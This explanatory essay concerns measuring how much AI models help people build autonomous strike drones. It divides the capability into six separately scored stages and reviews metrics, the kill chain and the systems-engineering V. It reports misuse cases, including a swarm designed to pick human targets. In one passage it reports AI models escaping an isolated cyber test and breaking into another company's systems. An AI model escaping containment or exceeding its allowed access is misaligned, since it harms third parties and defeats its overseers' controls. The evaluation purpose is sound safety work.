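# Splitting autonomous drone strike capability into stages that can be assessed separately

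## What is being assessed, and why anyone would split it up

An autonomous strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon to a target and performs part of the attack without a person at the controls. It may fly only the last stretch by itself, or it may also decide what to hit. Russia and Ukraine fly small attack drones in very large numbers. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that small attack drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. People still do most of the work, and a typical mission takes three to six of them to get one FPV drone to its target.

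Automating that labour has been a job for trained engineers. AI models that write software on request may change who can do it. Researchers use uplift assessments to test whether they do, by measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

### Who chooses the target

People use "autonomous" for two rather different kinds of drone. With the more common kind, a person picks the target and software finishes the flight. The Kyiv Independent describes a pilot clicking on a target while the video link still works, and the drone then heading for it even if jamming cuts the connection. The newspaper compares the software to the focus tracking in a decent camera. On current Ukrainian FPV drones, the software takes over for the last few hundred metres, according to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026).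 Engineers call this last part of the flight, with the target already in view, terminal guidance.

With the other machine, software also chooses what to strike. The US Department of Defense bases its main distinction on who makes that choice in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department counts a weapon as a lethal autonomous one if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (human "out of the loop"). If an operator watches and can halt the attack, the human is "on the loop". If the weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, the human is "in the loop" and the weapon is semi-autonomous. These categories don't depend on technical sophistication, so even a very capable drone that finds its way through jamming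 is semi-autonomous if it strikes only the vehicle an operator has marked.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not sharp. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points to the definition's phrase about target groups. It is unclear how the Pentagon reads that phrase, but in theory an operator could select a formation and leave the drone's computer vision to recognise it, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous. The definition may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, and CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that directs many drones at once as well as the drones themselves. It would therefore be better for an assessment to list which decisions the person keeps than to rely on the word "autonomous".

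Two CSIS papers disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia likely has, with the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no communication components for operator control, and enough onboard computing power to run recognition and decision software. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Most of the disagreement seems to be about how much a drone must do to count as fully autonomous. *Defining Autonomy* means a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and decides how to strike it. The paper on Russia describes independence in certain functions but doesn't call it comprehensive.

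In Ukraine, AI improves particular functions such as target recognition and navigation, but the systems typically do not find, select and engage a target on their own, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. At least some of the people who build these systems already think of them in parts. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that what exists now is "task-level autonomy", and listed the tasks as tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking on by vision.

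The software also has to do different things in the two kinds of drone. If a person marks the target, the software does not have to find it, so a model that is very bad at finding targets could still be of real use to the builder. If nobody marks the target, that weakness may cause the project to fail. The same test results therefore support different conclusions depending on which kind of drone the assessor has in mind.

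### Capability and uplift

Capability is what a model, or a person using one, can do under stated conditions. Uplift is the difference between what a given person or group achieves with access to AI and what they achieve without it. People often infer uplift from capability, and an invented example shows why they should not.

Suppose that a model writes software that finds 90 out of 100 vehicles in aerial photographs, but anyone can download a free program that finds 88. The model's uplift, meaning how much it improves a group's results, is then two vehicles in 100. On a second task, for which no free program exists, the group succeeds 5 times in 100 alone and 40 times with the model. The model scores much lower on the second task than on the first (40 against 90) but provides far more uplift (35 against 2).

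| Invented example | Group with the model | Same group without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting vehicles, free program available | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Second task, no free program | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

The example does not account for a possible difference between the model's score when it works alone and the score of a group that uses it. People may ignore the model's good advice or correct its mistakes.

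Uplift also depends on who the actor is. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno pictures each actor on a ladder whose rungs are money, expertise, materials and staff, with some already in place. A model may add rungs, but a state laboratory and a novice start at different heights and lack different rungs. Musheno judges a dangerous capability by how much closer it moves a particular actor to a specified harm, given the tools that actor already has. On this view, a result without a named actor and baseline hardly measures risk.

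The standard way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the design in its guidance on cyber risk. Some participants get the AI model, others get existing tools such as a search engine, and researchers compare what the two groups achieve. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a version with three groups, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group plans an attack with a model, another plans without one, and the third plans without a model on the first day and revises its plan with one on the second. Researchers can then separate how much a model helps in starting a plan from how much it helps in improving one. The second comparison is weaker because the group without a model has no second day, so some of the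 improvement could come from having another day to think.

Even a clean measurement does not settle how much uplift is too much. Amazon's threshold for cyber attacks refers to "material uplift" beyond publicly available tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) approves of measuring this in trials but objects that nobody has specified what counts as material. The Frontier Model Forum concedes much the same about words like "significant" and "meaningful", which leave the decision to each developer's judgement.

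Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people abused the company's Claude models, uses "uplift" more loosely to mean how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators infer this from the traces of real cases, where there is no control group. Their judgements are useful evidence, but they should not be compared directly with percentages from a trial, which measure a different quantity.

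### Why conventional weapons came late

Developers have a good deal of practice at this in biology and cybersecurity. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and the Forum lists nine benchmarks that members cite as evidence about these threats. Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the testing company Irregular released another benchmark of offensive hacking in late June 2026, and that Wiz and Vals AI have been developing their own.

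Conventional weapons, meaning guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones, have had much less of this kind of evaluation. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that AI companies have prioritized the worst imaginable outcomes. He says they hired specialists in CBRN weapons, funded work on them and repeatedly discussed them in risk reports, while terrorists continued to kill thousands of people a year with ordinary guns and explosives. He wants the companies to consider how probable a threat is as well as how large. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't count evaluations, but it is consistent with Anthropic's description of cyber and biology as "among the best-studied" risks.

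Convenience probably played a part too. CSIS notes that cyber operations take place entirely on computers and that AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check. A hacking test can run on the same kind of machine that a real attacker would target, but there is no equally convenient way to test a drone.

Two Anthropic publications changed the situation in September 2026. The first, a misuse report, named software for conventional weapons as a new category of abuse and described six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. One of the Russian projects was a drone swarm whose designers meant the onboard software to select targets, including people, and trigger detonation with no human in the loop. Anthropic also introduced new classifiers to detect and block such requests. The second publication reported simulation tests of how well models write flight software for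 armed drones. The six cases are only those that one company caught on its own service, so they do not show how common such work is. The people in the weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The simulation tests are evidence of what models can do working alone, and Anthropic states that they do not measure uplift directly.

### Six stages instead of one strike

A stage is one part of the task with its own input, output and score. A workable list for a strike drone has six stages: target detection, tracking, GPS-denied navigation (reaching a place when satellite positioning is missing or false), terminal guidance, airframe and payload integration, and electronic-warfare resilience (how much performance the drone keeps when radio links and satellite signals are disrupted).

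The simplest reason to assess the stages separately is that hardly anyone can test the whole capability. Armed forces can test it on their own ranges and under their own rules. Directive 3000.09 sets out procedures for ensuring that a weapon works as intended, stays within a geographic area and allows its operators to stop it. Even there, the process is slow enough to come under pressure. In a June 2026 letter to the defense secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision of the directive would compress testing and evaluation. Universities and AI companies have no such ranges, and a civilian who armed a drone to test it would be breaking the law in many places.

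Tests with real drones would be hard to afford in any case. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, five models made 540 launches each, which would use up to 2,700 real one-way drones, not counting any launched by a control group. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. CSIS argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military systems and that, after recent containment failures, testers should not try to do so. It is mainly referring to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated cyber test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

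Even if money and law were no obstacle, a single pass-or-fail test would measure uplift poorly. If a group gets two of the six stages working without AI and five with it, neither attempt produces a drone that can complete a strike. The whole-system test would therefore show no uplift, even though the group got three more stages working with AI. If a group with AI succeeds and a group without it fails, the result does not show which part of the work the model made possible, and safeguard designers need to know that. CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening. In cyber, the Frontier Model Forum suggests "bottleneck assessments", in which evaluators take the steps that usually stop an attacker and check whether a model does each one significantly better than the resources already available. Graders in the CBRN framework similarly mark each element of the attack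 plan.

Scoring stages separately can also give early warning. A test of the whole system may score zero for years, then rise suddenly once the last missing capability is in place. Stage scores can rise in the meantime. Anthropic lists early warning as a purpose of its future work on such tests. Its current tests are partly suited to this because they separate stronger models from weaker ones and include settings that no model has solved. How useful the warning is depends on how quickly capabilities improve. CSIS cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months.

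Assessing stages separately assumes that results for each stage help predict how the whole system performs, and they may not help much. A tracking program can score well when the tester shows it exactly where the target is at the start, then fail in the air because the detection program, which also passed its test, gave it the wrong spot. Studies in biology give a similar reason for caution. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants finished a multi-stage procedure. These results make it unsafe to assume that a gain in writing protocols carries over to laboratory work. They don't prove that the gain disappears,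 because the two studies tested different tasks and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect.

Stage scores can also understate what a group can build. If a team buys the one stage its model cannot produce, or a skilled member fills the gap, a drone that looked out of reach on the scores can work. The Frontier Model Forum similarly wants developers to consider cyber capabilities together because they may amplify one another in use. A table of six stage scores could therefore be wrong in either direction, and readers could not tell which from the table alone.

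## The six stages and what a score for each measures

Readers of a table of six stage scores need to know what the testers counted to get each number. Detection, tracking and navigation have established public measures, nearly all from civilian work such as traffic monitoring, search and rescue, and self-driving cars. Terminal guidance has an obvious measure but much less public testing. The measures below for the airframe and electronic warfare are closer to proposals. The stages are not listed in flight order, since a drone usually has to navigate to an area before it can detect anything there.

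### Target detection

Detection means finding objects of interest in an image. The program outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" and a confidence value. Testers compare these boxes with ones that people drew by hand. Precision is the share of the program's boxes that contain a real object of the right kind. Recall is the share of the real objects that the program found. If a photograph shows 10 cars and the program draws 8 boxes, 6 of them around different cars, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent.

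Boxes rarely fit exactly, so testers need a rule for what counts as a match. They usually divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect fit. A driving benchmark cited in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) requires at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. The user also chooses how confident the program must be before it reports a box, and a stricter setting usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision, the most common headline figure, summarises that trade-off in one number.

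A score depends at least as much on the difficulty of the pictures as on these rules. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), 68 percent of the 471,266 labelled objects in VisDrone, a standard benchmark of drone photographs, take up less than 32 by 32 pixels. The model in *Attention from Above* (2026) reached 45.1 percent precision and 35.0 percent recall on VisDrone, so it missed roughly two objects in three. It isn't necessarily a worse detector than one that scores 84 percent on larger objects in clearer pictures.

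High scores don't always carry over to real flights. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector with 78.6 percent precision and 84.0 percent recall on video from a real wilderness search and got no useful lead. *AegisBench* (2026) suggests that such failures are likely because the two standard datasets for finding people from the air come from calm, clear, well-lit days, while rescuers often fly at night, in storms or after floods. In its tests, low light reduced recall to zero on both datasets for all three detector designs.

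Precision and recall also don't measure how long detection takes. *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) tested a wide range of video detectors and found that most of the methods greatly increased the delay before detection while average precision held up well. The standard measures also don't give more weight to objects that matter more, so *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a driving metric that combines the quality of a detection with the object's relevance to a collision and the time the detection took. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) finds that research on accuracy typically leaves out how the detector fits into a working system, including whether it runs fast enough.

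### What a 10 percent miss rate means for the tracker

Of the things a detection score leaves out, the pattern of misses matters most for the next stage, tracking. Suppose a camera drone films a cyclist for one minute at 10 frames a second, and its detector misses the cyclist in 10 percent of frames. The tracker relies on these detections and stops tracking after three misses in a row.

If the misses are independent, the chance of missing three given frames in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. But a cyclist who is behind a tree in one frame is probably still behind it a tenth of a second later. Suppose each miss has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The chance of missing three given frames in a row is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.064, which is 64 times as high. The overall miss rate can still be 10 percent, as long as new runs of misses start less often.

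| One minute of video: 600 frames, about 60 missed | Independent misses | Misses in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate gaps | 54 | 12 |
| Average length of a gap | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Chance of missing three given frames in a row | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| Expected gaps of three frames or more | about 0.5 | about 8 |
| Chance of missing nine given frames in a row | one in a billion | about 1 in 60 |

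Both detectors have a recall of 90 percent. The tracker has a better than even chance of following the cyclist for the whole minute if the misses are independent, but if they come in runs it will almost certainly lose the cyclist, and several times if someone keeps restarting it.

Real trackers have limits of this kind, though the number varies. *Albireo* (2026), a system for video detection on small computers, keeps an object through at most two consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a driving system that loses an object after nine. The tracker that tolerates more misses is far less likely to lose an object when misses are random, but its advantage is much smaller when misses come in runs, as the last row of the table shows.

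Missed detections are likely to come in runs, because something that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats this correlation as the main technical difficulty in its safety guarantee. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give a real example in which a laser-based detector lost a car for three time steps before finding it again, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Their tracker starts with a 99.9 percent probability that the car exists. If it treats misses as random, with a 5 percent chance at each time step, three misses lower that probability to 11 percent, because three random misses (about 1 in 8,000) are much less likely than the 1 in 1,000 chance that there was no car. If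 it treats misses as persistent, the probability falls only to 87.5 percent.

In a simulation by Piazzoni et al., the length of each run of missed detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. The simulated self-driving car followed another vehicle, and a program replaced its sensors and hid the vehicle ahead for intervals of varying length. Each experiment ran at least 30 times. The car avoided more collisions as the share of time it detected the vehicle rose to about 75 percent, but further increases did not help. The 75 percent threshold applies to that car in that situation, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a drone.

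Short interruptions can still cause failures. In another of Piazzoni and colleagues' tests, the software repeatedly lost track of a pedestrian crossing the road and treated the person as a new object each time. It could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. A detector with 54 brief gaps might therefore be the worse one for a task that depends on estimating speed.

The detector usually gives no warning when it misses something. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a separate program could tell when a driving detector had missed something, using a scale on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The detector's own confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing. A monitor that examined single frames scored 0.686. *TRIM* argues that failures often build up gradually, but a monitor that examined several frames in succession scored only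 slightly higher, at 0.704.

An assessor should therefore ask for the lengths of the gaps as well as the recall. Testers can calculate the gap lengths from the same results if they tested the detector on labelled video, but not if they used a benchmark of separate photographs.

### Tracking

A tracker takes a video with a box around one object in the first frame and draws a box around the same object in every later frame. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of frames in which the tracker's box overlaps the correct box by enough. Testers calculate overlap the same way they do for detection.

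A second measure is time to loss. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as the number of frames before the tracker's box first fails to overlap the object, divided by the number of frames in the video. A tracker that first loses its object at frame 300 of 1,000 scores 0.3, even if it finds the object again at frame 310.

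The two measures can rank trackers differently. On one set of drone videos, a tracker with a success rate of 75.6 percent lasted for an average of 55.2 percent of the video before first losing its object. Another tracker had a slightly lower success rate, 74.2 percent, but lasted for 59.3 percent. Borne and colleagues point out that testing on a recording can make a tracker that has lost its object look better than it is. The recorded camera keeps following the object, so the tracker's search area may land on it again by luck. A drone steered by that tracker might have turned away and never seen the object again.

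*Visual object tracking performance measures revisited* (2015) explains that time to loss uses only the part of the video before the first failure. If the tracker fails at a hard moment near the start, testers learn nothing about how it would handle the rest. It makes sense to report both measures and to use videos whose difficult moments come at different points.

Neither measure accounts for computing speed unless the tester builds it in. Many tests wait for the tracker to finish each frame before showing the next, but the video does not pause during flight. When Borne's team simulated a tracker that produced only 10 results a second, each after a delay, its success rate on a standard set of drone videos fell from 82.8 to 63.9 percent. Average time to loss fell from 79.5 to 56.2 percent of the video. The tracking program was the same in both tests, so a stage score is incomplete without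 the processing speed.

### GPS-denied navigation

In this stage, the drone is given a destination and uses readings from its own sensors to navigate until it stops or signals that it has arrived. The natural measure is the distance from that point to the destination. In its simulated navigation test, Anthropic takes the median of this distance over five flights in conditions the model has not seen before, and counts how many of the five end within five metres.

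The median error and the count within five metres are both useful. Suppose five flights end 1, 2, 3, 150 and 200 metres from the destination. The median error is 3 metres, which looks very good even though two of the five drones got lost. The count within five metres is three out of five, which reflects those two failures.

Benchmarks also differ on whether a drone must declare that it has arrived. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, gave drones instructions such as "go to the black chair". They count a run as a success only if the model declares arrival within a set radius of the object while the object is in view. They also report "oracle success", the share of runs in which the drone came within the radius at any time, whether or not the model declared arrival. One small model came within the radius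 in 63.1 percent of runs but succeeded in only 21.2 percent. Their benchmark doesn't test the loss of GPS, but the distinction applies to any task that ends with an arrival.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain in *BEDI* that drone navigation benchmarks use different combinations of success, oracle success and distance error. An assessor who finds "70 percent" in one paper and "50 percent" in another can't rank the two systems without checking what each percentage measures.

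Position error on arrival also needs to be reported with the distance flown and the time spent without GPS. An error of 20 metres is poor after a flight of 200 metres but impressive after 20 kilometres. Even with that context, the figure doesn't show whether the error matters. A drone that inspects power lines can use its camera to correct a 20-metre error if it has a clear view of the right pylon, but a building may block that view.

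### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance takes a running estimate of the target's position, normally from the tracker, and outputs a series of steering commands. Testers score it by miss distance, usually the closest the drone comes to the target. Anthropic records the closest approach after every simulated launch but scores its models on the share of launches that hit. A civilian equivalent is landing a delivery drone on a marked pad, scored by distance from the centre of the pad.

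For landing, final position is a better measure than closest approach, because a drone that flies straight over the pad and comes down in the next garden can still score well on closest approach. Averages can also mislead. If nine landings are 0.2 metres off and the tenth is 50 metres off, the mean miss is about 5 metres and the median is 0.2 metres, but neither figure shows that there were nine good landings and one failure.

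Miss distance also doesn't reveal the cause of a miss. A drone that lands precisely on the wrong pad, 8 metres away, gets the same score as one that aims at the right pad and drifts 8 metres, even though the first drone steered flawlessly and its error came from detection or tracking. *Borrowed Eyes* (2026) shows the same problem in a real flight test. A very small indoor drone took its position from a camera carried by a four-legged robot and hovered within a few centimetres of its set position. The paper concludes that better precision would require faster visual estimation and that stiffer control would not help, so the hovering error doesn't measure flight control alone.

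Miss distance measures terminal guidance alone if testers count only flights in which the drone arrives with the pad in view. Counting every flight adds the effects of navigation and detection failures. Both measures are reasonable, but they can differ greatly for the same day of testing.

### Airframe and payload integration

Airframe work turns materials, components and finished software into an aircraft that can fly with its computer, camera and load. No public benchmark seems to measure how much an AI model helps with this. In a sensible civilian test, people would build an unarmed mapping drone and be scored on whether they finish it in the time allowed and whether it then stays in the air for a set period with its camera on board.

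The first of these is build success, which means getting something to work at all, with time to retry. The second is flight success, which means the finished aircraft works on a given flight. A team that fails eleven times and then builds a reliable drone has full build success and perhaps 95 percent flight success. Another team may finish on the first attempt but have a drone that fails on half its flights.

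Build scores depend heavily on things other than the model. The builders need materials, a workshop and practical skill, and a model can only advise them. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now, even where models supply the software. Evaluators should report the participants' previous experience, what equipment they had, and whether they could have bought an equivalent drone instead. A single successful build doesn't show whether the team could produce fifty.

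Payload integration means fitting a weapon to the aircraft so that it works. Scoring this stage raises problems that the other stages don't. An answer key would amount to instructions, whereas the key for a detection benchmark is harmless because it only shows where the cars are in some photographs. Even a list of which answers passed and which failed would help a builder choose between them. Civilian substitutes don't solve the problem, because a drone that carries a parcel shows only that it can lift the weight. Ordinary graders would also struggle to tell a correct answer from a plausible one, and they could not lawfully run experiments to find out.

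That leaves two acceptable options for payload integration. Experts with security clearance can judge a model's answers in a secure setting and publish only a coarse verdict, such as whether the model removes a significant obstacle for a named type of actor. Outsiders have to trust the verdict, and few people may be qualified to give it. If no such experts are available, the assessor should leave the stage unscored.

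When the weapon stage has no score, the other scores support a judgement only about an unarmed aircraft. Entering a zero would wrongly imply that the drone can never work as a weapon, and omitting the score from the calculation would wrongly imply that the stage never fails. If the unarmed version completes its mission in 30 of 100 flights, and adding a weapon only adds ways to fail, then the armed version could succeed in anywhere from zero to 30 of 100.

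For uplift, the gap matters more for some actors than for others. Suppose AI raises a group's successful unarmed flights from 10 in 100 to 30. The 20 extra successes may add no strikes if the group has no idea how to handle munitions, but most may lead to strikes if it is an armed force with years of practice. The assessment report should show the missing score next to the overall conclusion.

### Electronic-warfare resilience

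This last item is more a condition on the other stages than a step in the flight. Those stages are scored first without interference and then with it, and the measure is how far the scores fall.

A drop in score under interference is informative only alongside the starting score. If one system drops from 90 percent to 60 and another from 30 to 25, the second has lost less in both points and proportion, but the first still performs much better under interference. A system that hardly works in good conditions will also appear resilient, because its score has little room to fall. One model in Anthropic's navigation test could not reliably fly the route even with clean GPS, so its failures under interference reveal very little about the effect of interference. Assessors should publish both scores, not just the difference.

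Testers also need to report how severe the interference was. *AegisBench* provides a good civilian model in its tests of bad viewing conditions. It gives each type of degradation three levels and ties each level to a declared image property that a computer can check, so nobody has to judge severity by eye. Other researchers can then repeat the test at the same level or show that the claimed level was wrong. Testers could in principle define levels of simulated radio interference in the same way.

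Even a well-calibrated test of this sort covers only the conditions its designers chose. A real opponent, unlike fog or darkness, can watch what happens and change approach. The score also depends on which decisions remain with a person. If an operator has to approve the target over a radio link, losing the link can end the mission, and the test must count that as a failure even though the onboard software worked.

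| Stage | Input | Output | Usual or proposed measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target detection | Image | Labelled boxes | Precision and recall | Runs of misses, delay, relevance of the object, unfamiliar conditions |
| Tracking | Video and a first box | A box in every frame | Overlap and time to loss | Effect of the drone's own movement; often computing speed |
| GPS-denied navigation | Destination and sensor readings | Position on arrival | Distance from destination | Distance flown, time without GPS, whether the next stage can start from there |
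| Terminal guidance | Estimated target position | Steering commands | Miss distance | Cause of the miss; flights that never got this far |
| Airframe | Materials, components, software | Aircraft that flies | Build completion and sustained flight | Builders' skill and equipment, repeatability |
| Payload integration | Closed assessment only | Closed assessment only | Coarse verdict from cleared experts, or none | Everything that the public would need to check it |
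| Electronic-warfare resilience | Other stages' scores without interference | The same scores with interference | Fall in each score | An opponent who adapts; types of interference not tested |

Airframe and payload have separate rows because only one of them has a score that can be public.

### Where the list does not divide cleanly

The boundary between tracking and terminal guidance is the least clear. The tracker sends the object's position to the steering software, but steering also moves the camera, which changes the tracker's next image. Even if neither program is bad on its own, a small tracking error can cause a slightly wrong turn that puts the object near the edge of the frame, where the tracker may do even worse.

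Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards 360° Embodied UAV Tracking Without Turning*, measured how much a model's results can differ between recorded flights and flights it controls. Their simulated drones follow pedestrians, vehicles and other drones. In the recorded test, a model receives the pictures from an expert flight, so its mistakes never affect what it sees next. One model passed 131 of 150 scenarios on the recordings but only 8 when it flew the drone itself. A modified version passed slightly fewer on the recordings (126) but twice as many in flight (16).

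Stricter marking explains some of that collapse. The recorded test checks only distance, while the flight test also requires the object to stay visible and adds the model's computing delay. The flights are also long, averaging about 1,170 frames, and 15 invalid frames in a row count as failure. Li and colleagues report that the model with 8 passes followed its object for 22.6 percent of the required time on average. That is still a poor result, but it is more informative than a pass rate of 5 percent.

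The loop can also improve performance. In *Towards Quadruped-Provided Localization and Active Tracking for Micro-UAVs* (2026), a four-legged robot watched a small indoor drone and supplied its position. The drone's median error along its path was 11.0 centimetres when the robot kept its camera still, and about 7 centimetres when the robot moved the camera to follow the drone, because the camera stayed within the close range where its measurements were most accurate. The experiment had only 8 flights, but it shows that separate scores can underestimate the combined system as well as overestimate it.

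Research on self-driving cars suggests why recorded and live scores disagree, but also that the disagreement is limited. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a recorded test puts the software in situations an expert got into, while a live test puts it in situations its own actions created. Recorded tests can also mark down a good manoeuvre because the expert chose another. Yet *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings) between one well-designed recorded score and live driving scores. The comparison covered only 8 methods, and some ranked differently on the two scores. In earlier work, simple measures of distance from the expert's path had no reliable connection with live driving.

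For a drone, it is practical to test tracking and terminal guidance separately and then together. The steering software can be given the object's true position in an ideal-input test, which replaces the previous stage's imperfect output with correct data. The tracker can be tested on recorded video. A third test runs the two together, each using the other's real output. Anthropic's terminal guidance test resembles the third, because the model gets a box around the target only in the first frame and must write software that both tracks and steers. Its strike rate therefore measures two of the six stages together, and reporting it under terminal guidance alone would be misleading.

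A test that combines several stages needs measures that cover them together. *DeTrack* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four for simulated drones that follow objects through towns and parks: how often the object is visible, the average overlap between the predicted and true bounding boxes, how often the object is both visible and properly tracked, and whether the drone finishes close to it. An assessor can use these to distinguish a drone that kept its object in view but drew the box badly from one that flew in the wrong direction. The last measure uses only the final distance, so a drone that loses the object halfway and catches up by luck still passes.

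Loss of GPS fits under two headings, navigation and resilience, so it can be counted twice. Suppose that 90 of 100 flights arrive with GPS and 40 arrive without it. The score for GPS-denied navigation is 40 percent, and the fall under interference is 50 points. An assessor who marks the system down for both has counted the same 50 failed flights twice. Similarly, if AI help raises the 40 to 60, one improvement is counted as a gain in both navigation and resilience. Anthropic avoids this by scoring GPS interference under navigation and having no separate test for electronic warfare, although that leaves interference with radio links unmeasured.

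A grid would handle the overlap better than a list. The rows would be the stages that happen in flight, and the columns would be conditions such as clear signals, no GPS and a disrupted radio link. Each flight would then belong in one column, and the difference in scores between columns would measure resilience, which would not need its own row. Bad light and bad weather could also have columns.

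Airframe work fits into neither the rows nor the columns because it is finished before the first flight, but it still affects the scores. A camera that shakes in flight lowers the detection and tracking scores of software that did well on steady video, and an assessor who sees only those scores may blame the software. Testing all the software on one aircraft known to work separates software faults from airframe faults. The team's own aircraft then needs a separate test with software that already works.

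## Other ways to divide the task, and how to judge a division

Armed forces, engineers and benchmark designers each divide this kind of work in their own way, and none of them uses the six-stage list. An assessor who switches between divisions will see some weaknesses more easily and miss others.

### The kill chain

Military planners divide an attack by what has to happen to the target. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives six steps for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. People call this sequence the kill chain, although the doctrine also applies it to non-lethal missions such as airdrops.

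Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means confirming what it is and where it is, precisely enough to act. Tracking means watching it continuously. In the target step, staff decide what effect they want, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to bystanders, and get approval. Engaging means confirming that the target is hostile, giving the order and carrying out the attack. Assessing means finding out whether the attack had the intended effect. The steps don't always run in order. If the trackers lose the target, they may have to go back to the fix step or even the find step, and an armed drone that detects its own target may complete those two steps almost at once.

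The kill chain includes the decision to attack and the check afterwards, both of which the six-stage list omits. According to the U.S. Air Force, the kill chain's "target" step can take the longest because it has so many requirements. Faster detection software may therefore do little to speed up strikes by a force that still waits for approval. A criminal group that ignores the law can skip most of this step, so a model's poor score on it would not be reassuring.

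The chain is much less useful for questions about building a drone, because it starts with a working aircraft and a trained crew. It also puts terminal guidance in the same stage, "engage", as the paperwork for passing an order to an operator.

### The V and readiness levels

The best-known diagram of how engineers divide the work of building a system is the systems-engineering V. The US Federal Highway Administration's *High level SE Process Overview* describes its simplest form. Engineers start at the top left by recording what the users need, and turn those needs into requirements on the way down. They design and build the system at the bottom. On the way up the right side, they test it against the requirements and then validate it against the needs. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization* (2019) describes these last two steps as checking whether "the product was built right" and whether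 "the right product was built". For example, a search drone could meet every written requirement for speed and range and still be useless for finding lost hikers because none of the requirements accounted for trees.

Most of the right side of the V is integration, which the six-stage list includes only for the airframe and payload. NASA describes integration as engineering the interactions between subsystems, and its engineers check for harmful behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together. The handbook also warns against relying on a reused part's record in an earlier system, and the same warning applies to relying on a downloaded detector's excellent benchmark score when putting it on a drone.

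A project's position on the V is easy to misread. Barnum, Fisher and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Classical Modernization of the V-Model* that engineers first meant the V as a logical picture of a system's levels, not a sequence in time or a scale of maturity. But in the FHWA version, time runs from left to right. A mark halfway up the right side could therefore mean that a project has reached that stage, or only that some of its work concerns that level of the system. Anthropic charts two of its misuse cases on a V and another on the military's targeting cycle, so positions in its charts are not comparable across cases.

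Technology readiness levels rate a technology's maturity by the kind of test it has passed. The *TRA Guide* from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes nine levels, from paper studies at level 1 through laboratory demonstrations at about level 4 to successful operation in the intended environment at level 9. GAO states that a readiness assessment doesn't determine whether the system can reach its performance goals, so two navigation programs can have the same level even if one reaches its destination twice as often as the other.

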